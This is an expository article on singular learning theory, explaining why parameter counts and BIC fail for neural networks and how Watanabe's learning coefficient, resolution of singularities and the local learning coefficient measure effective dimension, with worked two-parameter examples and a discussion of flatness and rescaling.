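# Singular learning theory and the effective dimension of neural networks

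## Why counting parameters fails for neural networks

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, in the late 1990s. The theory deals with statistical models in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions, and neural networks are its best-known application. In such models, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much freedom the model has to fit data. Watanabe replaced it with a number that depends on the shape of the loss around the best parameters and can be far smaller.

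### More parameters than data

A model with enough parameters can fit almost any data. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten measurements exactly, noise included, and still be badly wrong between them. Statisticians call this overfitting. The classical remedy is to penalise the model for each parameter, so that adding one is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by some minimum amount. The aim is good generalisation, which means accurate prediction on new data from the same source as the training data.

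Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. A network is a function composed of simple layers, and its parameters are the weights that connect one layer to the next. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. One, a small version of the Inception network, had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, it correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images.

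Zhang and colleagues then replaced the training labels with random ones and repeated the training. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a bigger network learned a million random labels from 1,000 categories with 95.20% accuracy. They also showed by construction that a two-layer network with only 2n + k parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points that have k coordinates each.

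The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, optimiser and parameter count, so none of these alone can explain why the network generalised in one run but not in the other. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the functions gradient descent can reach do not form a simple class, because the network could not then have fitted the random labels. This rules out the explanation that gradient descent only ever reaches a small and simple part of what the network could express. They add that the classical theorems still hold. Those theorems guarantee good generalisation for simple classes of functions but leave open how a complex class will do on a particular problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similarly narrow conclusion, that bounds based on architecture alone are too weak and a useful one must also account for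 something else, such as the size of the weights, a prior or the geometry of the data.

Some researchers find none of this surprising. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that statisticians have worked for decades with models that have arbitrarily many parameters, and that many large language models have too much training data to count as overparametrised. These points make the situation seem less paradoxical, but the problem with counting parameters remains, since a network with fewer parameters than data points may still contain many that have no effect on its output.

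The training data also don't determine which function a network learns. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compared independently trained networks that had memorised the same random labels, and found that the networks agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. Something other than fit to the training data must therefore determine which function a network learns. Many proposed explanations rely on the idea that training prefers simple functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to its generalisation. Singular learning theory does have a theorem that connects its measure of complexity to generalisation. The theorem concerns Bayesian prediction as the amount of data grows, so explaining it requires some terms from Bayesian statistics.

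### Models, losses and posteriors

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each setting w of its d parameters. For regression with a network that computes a function f(x, w), the standard model assumes that y equals f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The data are n independent examples from an unknown true distribution q.

The training loss is the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the n examples:

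Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

In the regression case this is half the mean squared error plus a constant. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity on a fresh example. It differs only by a constant from the Kullback-Leibler divergence

K(w) = E[ log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, w) ],

where E stands for the average over the true distribution. K(w) is zero when the model with parameter w matches the truth and positive otherwise. The optimal set consists of all parameters with the lowest population loss. If the model can represent the truth exactly, these are the points where K(w) = 0.

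A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. The data turn it into the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), so that parameters with a low training loss gain probability at the expense of the rest. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior, and never settles on a single w. The factor that makes the posterior sum to one is the marginal likelihood,

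Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw.

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model, including its prior, assigns to the data before anyone fits its parameters. Statisticians use it to compare models. A model scores well if much of its prior probability lies on parameter settings that fit the data. A single setting that fits very well adds little if most others fit poorly.

The Fisher information matrix I(w) is a d × d matrix that measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters. In the regression case, its (i, j) entry is the average of (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ) over inputs. For a small step v away from w, vᵀI(w)v measures how much the predicted distribution changes, to leading order. If vᵀI(w)v is zero for some nonzero v, the matrix is degenerate, and a small step along v leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

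### What holds in a regular model

A model is regular if each parameter setting w gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix I(w) is positive definite at every w, meaning vᵀI(w)v is positive for every nonzero vector v. Ordinary linear regression is the standard example. A model that fails either condition is singular.

In a regular model that can represent the truth, the optimal set is a single point w₀, and near it the divergence is a quadratic bowl:

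K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀)

The training loss has nearly the same shape around its own minimum ŵ. Since the posterior contains the exponential of minus n times that loss, it approaches a Gaussian around ŵ with a width of order 1/√n in every direction. The marginal likelihood then becomes a Gaussian integral, which anyone can evaluate in closed form:

Zₙ ≈ φ(ŵ) · exp(−nLₙ(ŵ)) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · det I(w₀)^(−1/2)

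This step is the Laplace approximation. Taking minus the logarithm and dropping everything that does not grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

The first term measures the misfit, the second penalizes parameters, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest total. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the penalty geometrically. The posterior concentrates in a ball around w₀ with radius of order n^(−1/2). The prior probability of such a ball is of order n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of n^(−d/2) is (d/2) log n. Each parameter adds (1/2) log n to the penalty because the data must narrow it down from the breadth of the prior to a width of order 1/√n.

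BIC gives an absurd result for the Inception network above. With n = 50,000, half of log n is about 5.4, so the penalty for 1,649,402 parameters is about 8.9 million. Guessing with equal probability among the ten classes has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. The penalty is almost eighty times that loss, so BIC would favor blind guessing even if the network fit the data perfectly. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) considers this argument against deep networks and calls it a serious mathematical error. The derivation of BIC requires the Fisher matrix to be positive definite at the optimum, and for neural networks it is not.

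### A network with two parameters

The failure is already visible in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = a · tanh(bx)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose that the true function is zero everywhere, so that y is pure noise. Then

K(a, b) = ½ a² E[tanh²(bx)].

This is zero whenever a = 0, because the unit then contributes nothing to the output, and whenever b = 0, because tanh(0) = 0. The optimal set is therefore the two coordinate axes of the (a, b) plane, which cross at the origin.

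The Fisher matrix is degenerate at every point of this cross. The derivative of the output with respect to a is tanh(bx), and the derivative with respect to b is a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)). Where a = 0, the derivative with respect to b is zero for every input, so the only entry of the matrix that can be nonzero is E[tanh²(bx)]. Where b = 0, the derivative with respect to a is zero for every input, so the only entry that can be nonzero is a²E[x²]. At the origin, all four entries are zero.

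Near the origin, tanh(bx) is approximately bx, so K(a, b) ≈ ½ a²b² E[x²]. The lowest-order term has degree four, so a quadratic bowl cannot approximate K there. Suppose E[x²] = 1, the prior is flat and n = 10,000. For a small fixed b, the posterior as a function of a is a bell curve of width 1/(|b|√n), which is 0.1 at b = 0.1 and 1 at b = 0.01. The full posterior is shaped like a cross whose arms thicken towards the centre. The arms become thinner as n grows, but the posterior never becomes Gaussian.

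If the true function is instead tanh(x), the optimal set shrinks to two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which give the same function because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). As long as the inputs vary, the Fisher matrix is positive definite at both points, and the regular calculation holds near each. The network is still singular, because the definition applies to all parameters, not just the optimal ones. But the penalty of (2/2) log n is right when the true function is tanh(x) and too high when it is zero, so a count based only on the architecture can't give the right penalty in both cases.

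In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe works through the next larger case, a network with two hidden units, f(x) = a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with a true function of zero. The network outputs zero if each unit outputs zero on its own, which can happen in four ways, since either weight of each unit may be zero. It also outputs zero if the units cancel, with b = d and a = −c, or with b = −d and a = c. Each of these six possibilities is a plane in the four-dimensional parameter space, and all six planes pass through the origin.

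### Where degeneracy comes from

Degeneracy means that parameters can vary with little or no change in the loss. In neural networks it has several sources, which differ in whether the parameters can vary continuously and whether this freedom depends on the data.

| Source | What can change without effect | Kind of freedom | Depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused unit | the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are zero | continuous | yes |
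| Duplicated units | how two units with equal incoming weights share their output | continuous | yes |
| Constant input | the weights on an input that is always zero | continuous | yes |
| Rescaling (ReLU units) | incoming weights multiplied by c > 0, outgoing weights divided by c | continuous | no |
| Swapped units | the order of the hidden units in a layer | discrete | no |
| Sign change (tanh units) | the signs of all incoming and outgoing weights of a unit | discrete | no |

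The discrete symmetries matter least. A layer of H hidden units has H! orderings that all compute the same function, so the optimal set contains many copies of each solution. If the loss is quadratic around each copy, the posterior is a sum of equal Gaussians. The copies then multiply the marginal likelihood by a fixed factor, which only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the (d/2) log n penalty is still correct. A network with only this kind of ambiguity would meet the definition of singular but could be treated as regular for most practical purposes.

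Rescaling is different because it is continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights restores the original function. The same works for any positive factor, so every ReLU unit whose weights are not all zero has a direction in which they can change without changing the function. Murfet and colleagues therefore note that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, whatever the true function is.

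Rescaling removes only one dimension per hidden unit, though. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and 1,209,866 parameters, so rescaling removes 512 dimensions, or 0.04% of the parameter count. If the effective dimension of such a network is far below its parameter count, nearly all of the difference must have other causes.

The main candidates depend on the data. An unused unit can be part of an optimal solution only if the true function does not need that unit. Similarly, if b = d in the two-unit network, only the sum a + c affects the output, but a network that needs every unit cannot use two of them for the same job. There is some experimental evidence that the labels influence how much of a network's capacity is in use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the random-label experiment with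 three kinds of network and examined the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions that a layer passes on. The inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. In a purely linear network, a low-rank layer leaves some combinations of the next layer's weights without any effect. In a nonlinear network, rank is at best a rough indicator of degeneracy in the loss.

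Researchers disagree about whether this kind of degeneracy is exact in practice. A network trained on natural images or text may use every unit at least slightly, in which case the free directions would be only nearly flat. The essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is short for singular learning theory) rejects the common claim that machine learning models are singular in the limit of infinite data.

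### Flat directions and true singularities

If all degeneracy consisted of free parameters, the repair would be easy. Suppose that a model has two parameters and that K(a, b) = a². Then b does nothing, the optimal set is the smooth line a = 0, and a statistician can delete b and carry on with one parameter. Murfet and colleagues call the general version of this case minimally singular. Near each optimal point there are coordinates in which

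K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + cᵣwᵣ²

with positive coefficients and r smaller than d. The loss rises in r directions and stays flat in the other d − r, the Laplace approximation works in the r directions that matter, and the charge becomes (r/2) log n. The rank of the Fisher matrix at the optimum gives the right count.

That method fails at a crossing. The introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, another name for the learning coefficient) shows this with K(a, b) = a²b², which is the tanh network near the origin up to a constant. All second derivatives are zero at the origin, so counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards gives zero effective parameters. That would mean the model's predictions never change, but they do change as soon as both parameters are nonzero. Neither parameter can be deleted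 as free, because a can vary without changing the predictions only while b is zero, and b only while a is zero.

A singularity in the strict sense is a point like this one, where the optimal set has a crossing or a cusp. A flat direction alone does not create a singularity. In the tanh network, the line a = 0 is flat, but it is smooth everywhere except at the origin. The Fisher matrix is degenerate in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. It is degenerate even for K(w) = w⁴, which has one parameter, a single optimal point and no flat direction, because the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic near that point. All these cases have an unusually large volume of nearly optimal parameters, and Watanabe's learning coefficient measures how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance for error goes to zero.

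A singularity does not always bring a further reduction. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studied networks whose units compute polynomials. The functions that such a network can express form a geometric space of their own, which also has singular points. Graziani proved that at a class of these points the learning coefficient does not drop, although one would expect it to. The effective dimension there equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's continuous symmetries, as it does at an ordinary point. Finding the size of the reduction therefore requires a calculation for each kind of point.

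### History of the theory

Statisticians noticed early that the usual rules for choosing a model fail for neural networks. In 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui wrote about the difficulty of choosing the size of a layered network with the Akaike information criterion, which, like BIC, penalises each parameter. In 1999 Fukumizu worked out the generalisation error of linear networks with surplus parameters. Another line of work grew out of Shun-ichi Amari's information geometry, which uses the Fisher matrix to measure distances between models. Where the matrix is degenerate, it has no inverse. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* explains that the Cramér-Rao bound, the classical limit on the precision of an estimate, then no longer applies, and the maximum likelihood estimate does not become Gaussian even with unlimited data. *Dead Directions* (2026) notes that information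 geometry presupposes a well-defined metric and so doesn't help on the set where the metric degenerates, which is where Watanabe's theory starts.

Watanabe applied algebraic geometry, the study of the zero sets of equations, to singular models. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) proved that minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood still grows like a multiple of log n in these models. Twice that multiple equals the parameter count in a regular model but is smaller in neural networks. The proof used Sato's b-function, a polynomial that algebraic analysis attaches to any analytic function. To calculate the multiple for a given model, Watanabe used Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which supplies new coordinates in which even a complicated crossing becomes a product of powers. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines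 with Singularities* added that the total penalty is far below BIC's if the prior is positive everywhere, even when the model does not contain the true distribution. Watanabe published a journal version, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, in 2001 and gave the full account in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

Singular learning theory has always applied to more than neural networks. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) classes almost every model that extracts hidden structure from data as singular. Examples include mixtures of Gaussians, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines and matrix factorisations. Yet the theory had little influence on deep learning for two decades, as Murfet and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper, written as an invitation to the field. Daniel Murfet and collaborators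 then used the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training, a programme called developmental interpretability. Pepin Lehalleur (2024) includes it among the recent applications in *Singular learning theory*.

AI safety researchers then took up the subject because two networks with the same training loss can contain different internal mechanisms and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Levine notes that testing on familiar kinds of data cannot distinguish such networks. A theory of which solution learning selects would help to predict these differences. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, treats singular learning theory as a useful guide for this purpose, but cautions that most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning and that gradient descent need not find the parameters with the highest posterior probability.

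The central claim for a Bayesian learner is that a network has a lower effective dimension than its parameter count near a degenerate point of the optimal set, because an unusually large volume of nearby parameters predicts almost as well as the best ones. The posterior weighs a region by its volume as well as its fit, so when two regions fit the truth equally well, a growing share of the posterior goes to the more degenerate one as data accumulate. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* states this as a preference for the region with the lower learning coefficient. Watanabe proved that the same coefficient sets the Bayesian generalisation error, so the regions that gain probability are also those from which the learner predicts best. A network with millions of parameters can therefore generalise like a much smaller model.

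## Effective dimension measured by the volume of low-loss parameters

Watanabe's definition of the learning coefficient begins with a volume. Let L₀ be the lowest population loss that any parameter reaches, and write K(w) for the excess L(w) − L₀. If the model can represent the truth, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence K(w) from before. For a tolerance ε > 0, define

V(ε) = volume of the set of all w with K(w) < ε

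The theory assumes a bounded parameter space, so V(ε) is finite, and it shrinks as ε does. Watanabe proved that for small ε it always follows a law of the same form:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1 and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The law requires K to be analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Networks of tanh units normally meet this condition, but ReLU networks may not, because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero.

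In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Near the single optimal point, K is a quadratic bowl, so the set K(w) < ε is an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε and whose volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent is λ, so 2λ equals d, which is why 2λ serves as the effective dimension. As long as some optimal point lies inside the parameter space, 2λ cannot be larger than d, because a smooth function rises at most quadratically from its minimum and the low-loss set therefore always contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε.

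*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) explains λ in terms of information. Singling out a set that fills a fraction p of the parameter space takes −log₂ p bits, so a set that fills one eighth of the space takes three bits. Halving a small tolerance ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so the learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A regular model with ten parameters needs five bits for each halving, whereas a singular model of the same size may need only one or two. If m is greater than 1, the logarithmic factor in the volume slightly changes the number of bits, but the change vanishes as ε goes to zero.

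### Examples with two parameters

Let the parameters x and y each range from −1 to 1, so that the parameter space is a square of area 4. For K = x² + y², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent λ is 1 and the effective dimension is 2, as expected for a regular minimum with two parameters.

For K = x², the loss does not depend on y. The low-loss set is the strip |x| < √ε, which has width 2√ε, length 2 and area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and the effective dimension is 1. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* traces this idea of dimension to Hermann Weyl's work on the volume of tubes. The volume of a thin tube around a surface scales as the tube's radius raised to the number of directions that lead away from the surface.

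For K = x²y², the optimal set is a cross, and the low-loss condition becomes |xy| < δ with δ = √ε. Take the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. If x is below δ, every y up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of δ. If x is above δ, y must stay below δ/x, which contributes the integral of δ/x from δ to 1, or δ·log(1/δ). The four quarters together have the area

V(ε) = 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)) = 4√ε + 2√ε · (−log ε)

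The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Each arm of the cross has the exponent 1/2 on its own, and the crossing only adds a logarithmic factor. The network a·tanh(bx) has this local form when the true function is zero, so its effective dimension is 1 although it has two parameters.

Lau and colleagues use K = x²y⁴ as an example of a stronger degeneracy. The condition is now |x|y² < δ. In the positive quarter, every x qualifies when y is below √δ, and x must be below δ/y² when y is larger. These two regions have areas √δ and √δ − δ, so the total over four quarters is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). This gives λ = 1/4, m = 1, and an effective dimension of only 1/2. The low value again does not depend on the crossing, because at every other point of the line y = 0, K grows like y⁴ as y moves away from zero, which already gives the exponent 1/4.

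The cusp K = (y² − x³)² behaves differently. Its optimal set is the curve y² = x³, which has two smooth branches that meet in a sharp tip at the origin. Anywhere else on the curve, K grows like the square of the distance from the curve, so the low-loss set is a thin strip and λ = 1/2. To find the exponent at the tip, substitute x = δ^(1/3)·s and y = δ^(1/2)·t, again with δ = √ε. The condition |y² − x³| < δ turns into |t² − s³| < 1, which no longer contains ε. In the new coordinates, this region has a long tail along each branch, but the tails thin out fast enough for the total area to be finite, about 8. The substitution scales areas by δ^(1/3) · δ^(1/2) = δ^(5/6), so near the tip

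V(ε) ≈ 8δ^(5/6) = 8ε^(5/12)

The singularity at the tip therefore lowers the learning coefficient there to 5/12, compared with 1/2 on the rest of the curve.

| K(x, y) | λ | Effective dimension 2λ | m | Share of the square with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| x² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
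| (y² − x³)² | 5/12 | 5/6 | 1 | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| x²y⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 19% | 2.0% |

The shares also show that λ may not determine which low-loss set is larger until the tolerance is very small. The cusp has a lower λ than the cross, so its low-loss set must eventually be larger. But it is still smaller at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and the order reverses only near 10⁻¹⁰. The exponents differ by 1/12, and at larger tolerances the logarithmic factor from the point where the cross's lines meet outweighs that difference.

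### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

Direct calculation of areas works only for simple functions. Watanabe's general method uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior and z a complex number with positive real part. To see what this has to do with volume, take a flat prior and group the parameters by their value of K. The volume of parameters with K between t and t + dt is V′(t)dt, so the integral equals ∫ t^z V′(t) dt. If V(t) = c·t^λ for t up to 1, it comes to cλ/(z + λ). This expression still makes sense for negative z, except at z = −λ, where it becomes infinite. Such a point is a pole. A factor (−log t)^(m−1) in the volume raises the power of (z + λ) in the denominator to m.

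In general, ζ extends to the whole complex plane apart from a set of poles, all negative rational numbers. The pole closest to zero is −λ, and its order is m. For K = x²y² on the unit square, the integral splits into two equal factors, giving ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². This has a double pole at −1/2, matching λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For K = x²y⁴, the integral is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), and the pole closest to zero is −1/4.

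These integrals were easy because K was a product of powers. Hironaka's theorem brings any other analytic K into this shape through a set of coordinate patches, or charts, each with a map w = g(u) such that

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

|det g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|

with whole numbers kⱼ and hⱼ and a positive function b. This is the normal-crossing form. The determinant appears because the map g stretches and squeezes volume, and the integral must account for that. Each coordinate uⱼ now contributes a factor ∫ |uⱼ|^(2kⱼz + hⱼ) duⱼ, which has a pole at z = −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The learning coefficient is therefore the smallest ratio

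λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

over all coordinates and all charts. Coordinates with kⱼ = 0 don't count, since K does not depend on them. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in any one chart that reach the minimum. A prior that is positive on the optimal set changes the constant c but neither λ nor m. If the prior vanishes there, it adds to the exponents hⱼ and can raise λ.

The basic tool for finding such coordinates is the blow-up, which replaces a point by the set of directions through it. Take three valleys that cross at the origin, K = x²y²(x − y)². In this form K is not a product of powers of two coordinates, because it has three factors that vanish at the origin. Substitute x = u and y = uv, so that v is the slope of the line from the origin to (x, y). Then

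K = u⁶ · v² · (1 − v)²

and the determinant of the substitution is u. The three valleys have different slopes, so the blow-up separates them. The valley y = 0 now lies at v = 0 and the valley x = y at v = 1, while the third, x = 0, is vertical and appears in the second chart, where x and y swap roles. Near any point of either chart at most two factors vanish, so K has normal-crossing form. The coordinate u has h = 1 and 2k = 6, which gives the ratio 2/6. Each valley has h = 0 and 2k = 2, which gives 1/2. The minimum is λ = 1/3. Two crossing valleys of this kind leave λ at 1/2, but a third one through the same point lowers it.

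The cusp requires three blow-ups in succession. In one of the resulting charts they combine into x = u²t and y = u³t², and the loss becomes

K = u¹² · t⁶ · (t − 1)²

with determinant u⁴t². The ratios are 5/12 for u, 3/6 for t and 1/2 for t − 1. The smallest is 5/12, as the scaling argument found, and only one coordinate reaches it, so m = 1.

The number of charts and substitutions grows quickly with the number of parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call explicit resolution notoriously difficult and generally impractical. They present what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. It uses the Newton polygon of K. Each term xⁱyʲ of K contributes the point (i, j) and everything above and to the right of it, and the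 polygon is the convex hull of all these regions. If the coordinates are well chosen and the diagonal i = j enters the polygon at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For the cusp, the terms y⁴, x³y² and x⁶ give points on one line, which the diagonal meets at (12/5, 12/5), so λ = 5/12.

The choice of coordinates matters even for K = (y − x)². Its minima form a straight line and λ = 1/2, but the polygon of x² − 2xy + y² gives λ = 1. Using y − x as a coordinate corrects this. Earlier methods searched for such substitutions one at a time and could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identified these cases and treated them separately, which let them bound the number of steps. For networks with more than two free parameters, researchers rely on exact results for special families or on sampling estimates.

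### The local learning coefficient

Different parts of the optimal set can have different exponents. The one-parameter function K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has two minima, with λ = 1/2 at w = −1 and λ = 1/4 at w = 1. The total volume is the sum of the volumes near the two minima, and for small ε the term with the smaller exponent dominates, so the whole function has λ = 1/4. In general, a model's learning coefficient is the smallest exponent on its optimal set.

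A trained network sits near one particular solution, which need not be the most degenerate one or even a global minimum. Lau and colleagues therefore define the local learning coefficient (LLC) at a local minimum w* of the population loss L. They consider a closed ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss than w*, and measure the volume of the parameters in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. The LLC, λ(w*), is the exponent of ε in the law for this volume, and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. The ball must be small enough to exclude more degenerate solutions nearby. For example, a point on the cusp curve 0.01 from the tip has an LLC of 1/2, but a ball around it that reaches the tip would give 5/12.

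The LLC does not depend on how one chooses to write down the parameters. Lau and colleagues prove this for any change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Near w*, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. If Ṽ(ε) is the low-loss volume in the new coordinates, then

c₁ · V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ · V(ε)

Multiplying a volume by a bounded factor can't change its exponent or the power of its logarithm, so λ and m stay the same. The volume at any fixed ε does change, so the invariance holds only in the limit ε → 0.

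The condition on the inverse is necessary because a substitution without a smooth inverse can change the exponent unless the prior is transformed too. Suppose K = w², with λ = 1/2, and set w = s³. This substitution is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero. The loss becomes s⁶, and a flat prior on s gives an exponent of 1/6. If the flat prior on w is instead transformed to s, its density is proportional to s², and the rule gives the original value, (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

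### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The idea that broad minima generalise well is older than the LLC. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that a good minimum lies in a large connected region where the error is nearly constant. Their measure of flatness is essentially V(ε) at one fixed ε, whereas λ describes how V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero. The two measures agree once ε is small enough, because the minimum with the lower λ then has the larger low-loss volume.

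At a larger tolerance they can disagree. On the square from before, the round bowl x² + y² has λ = 1 and the steep valley 10,000x² has λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.01, the bowl has a low-loss area of 0.031 and the valley only 0.004, so the bowl is flatter. The valley has the larger area when ε is below about 0.00016, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ its area is about thirteen times the bowl's.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection to flatness. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network, as described above, leaves its function and therefore its generalisation unchanged, but they proved that it can make a minimum almost arbitrarily sharp by several common measures.

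One ReLU unit with positive weights a and b, f(x) = b·max(0, ax), shows this. If the true function is max(0, x), then K = (ab − 1)² up to a constant factor. The optimal parameters form the curve ab = 1, and they all give the same function. On this curve, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Another measure, ε-sharpness, uses the highest loss within a small fixed distance of a minimum. For a distance of 0.02, that loss is about 0.0008 around (1, 1) and about 4 around (0.01, 100).

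Volume fails for a different reason, which is that the low-loss region has infinite area. At each positive a, the low-loss values of b fill an interval of length 2√ε/a, and the integral of this length over all positive a diverges. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and nonzero weights in both layers, so by this measure all of these minima are equally flat. The learning coefficient avoids both problems. Rescaling is an invertible linear map, which leaves λ unchanged, so λ is 1/2 at every point of the curve ab = 1. In a bounded parameter space the area is finite, and the choice of boundary affects only the constant c.

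Dinh and colleagues also considered arbitrary changes of coordinates, including maps that make a minimum at zero look sharper or flatter at will by replacing θ with (θ² + b)^a · θ near it, where b ≥ 0 and a > −1/2. If b is positive, the map is smooth with a smooth inverse, so λ does not change. If b is zero, the map is a pure power of θ, like the cube root above, and λ can change. The rescaling objection therefore does not apply to the learning coefficient, and the objection about general coordinates applies only when the change of coordinates or its inverse is not smooth.

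Others responded by repairing the flatness measures. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a Hessian-based measure by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the second derivative with respect to a is 2b² on the optimal curve, and multiplying it by a² always gives 2. The correction removes the dependence on layer-wise rescaling but still uses only second derivatives, which are all zero where the two lines of minima of x²y² cross.

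*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling also changes gradients, so the same argument would count against training networks by gradient descent. Invariant measures can also miss differences that affect training. The points (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) have the same λ and compute the same function, but gradient descent is unstable at (10, 0.1) for step sizes above about 0.01, and at (1, 1) only above 0.5. A training run with a step size of 0.1 could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). So coordinate-dependent sharpness can influence which solution training finds, even though it does not measure how well a given function generalises.

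### Rank, determinant and effective number of parameters

The rank of the Hessian at a minimum is the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that at every local minimum of an analytic loss

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ(w*)

Their proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss splits into a sum of squares, u₁² + … + u_r², and a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part. Adding the remainder cannot enlarge the low-loss set, so λ must be at least r/2, the value for the squares alone. If the remainder is zero, the other coordinates are free parameters and the rank r equals 2λ. For the loss x²y², at the point where the two lines of zero loss cross, the rank is 0 and 2λ is 1.

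Muta and Imaizumi also give an example from an actual model, reduced-rank regression. The model multiplies a 10 × 2 matrix U by a 2 × 3 matrix V, so it has 26 parameters, and the true matrix has rank one. Many pairs (U, V) reproduce the true matrix exactly, and the paper compares three of them. At two of these, the Hessian ranks are 14 and 21, equal to 2λ. At the third, the second column of U and the second row of V are both zero. A direct count gives a Hessian rank of 12 there, but λ = 7, so the effective dimension is 14. The difference comes from a degree-four term, |p|²·|q|², whose second derivatives are zero at this point. Here p has nine entries and q has two. Keeping both entries of q near zero is the least restrictive way to keep the product small, so the term adds 2 to the effective dimension.

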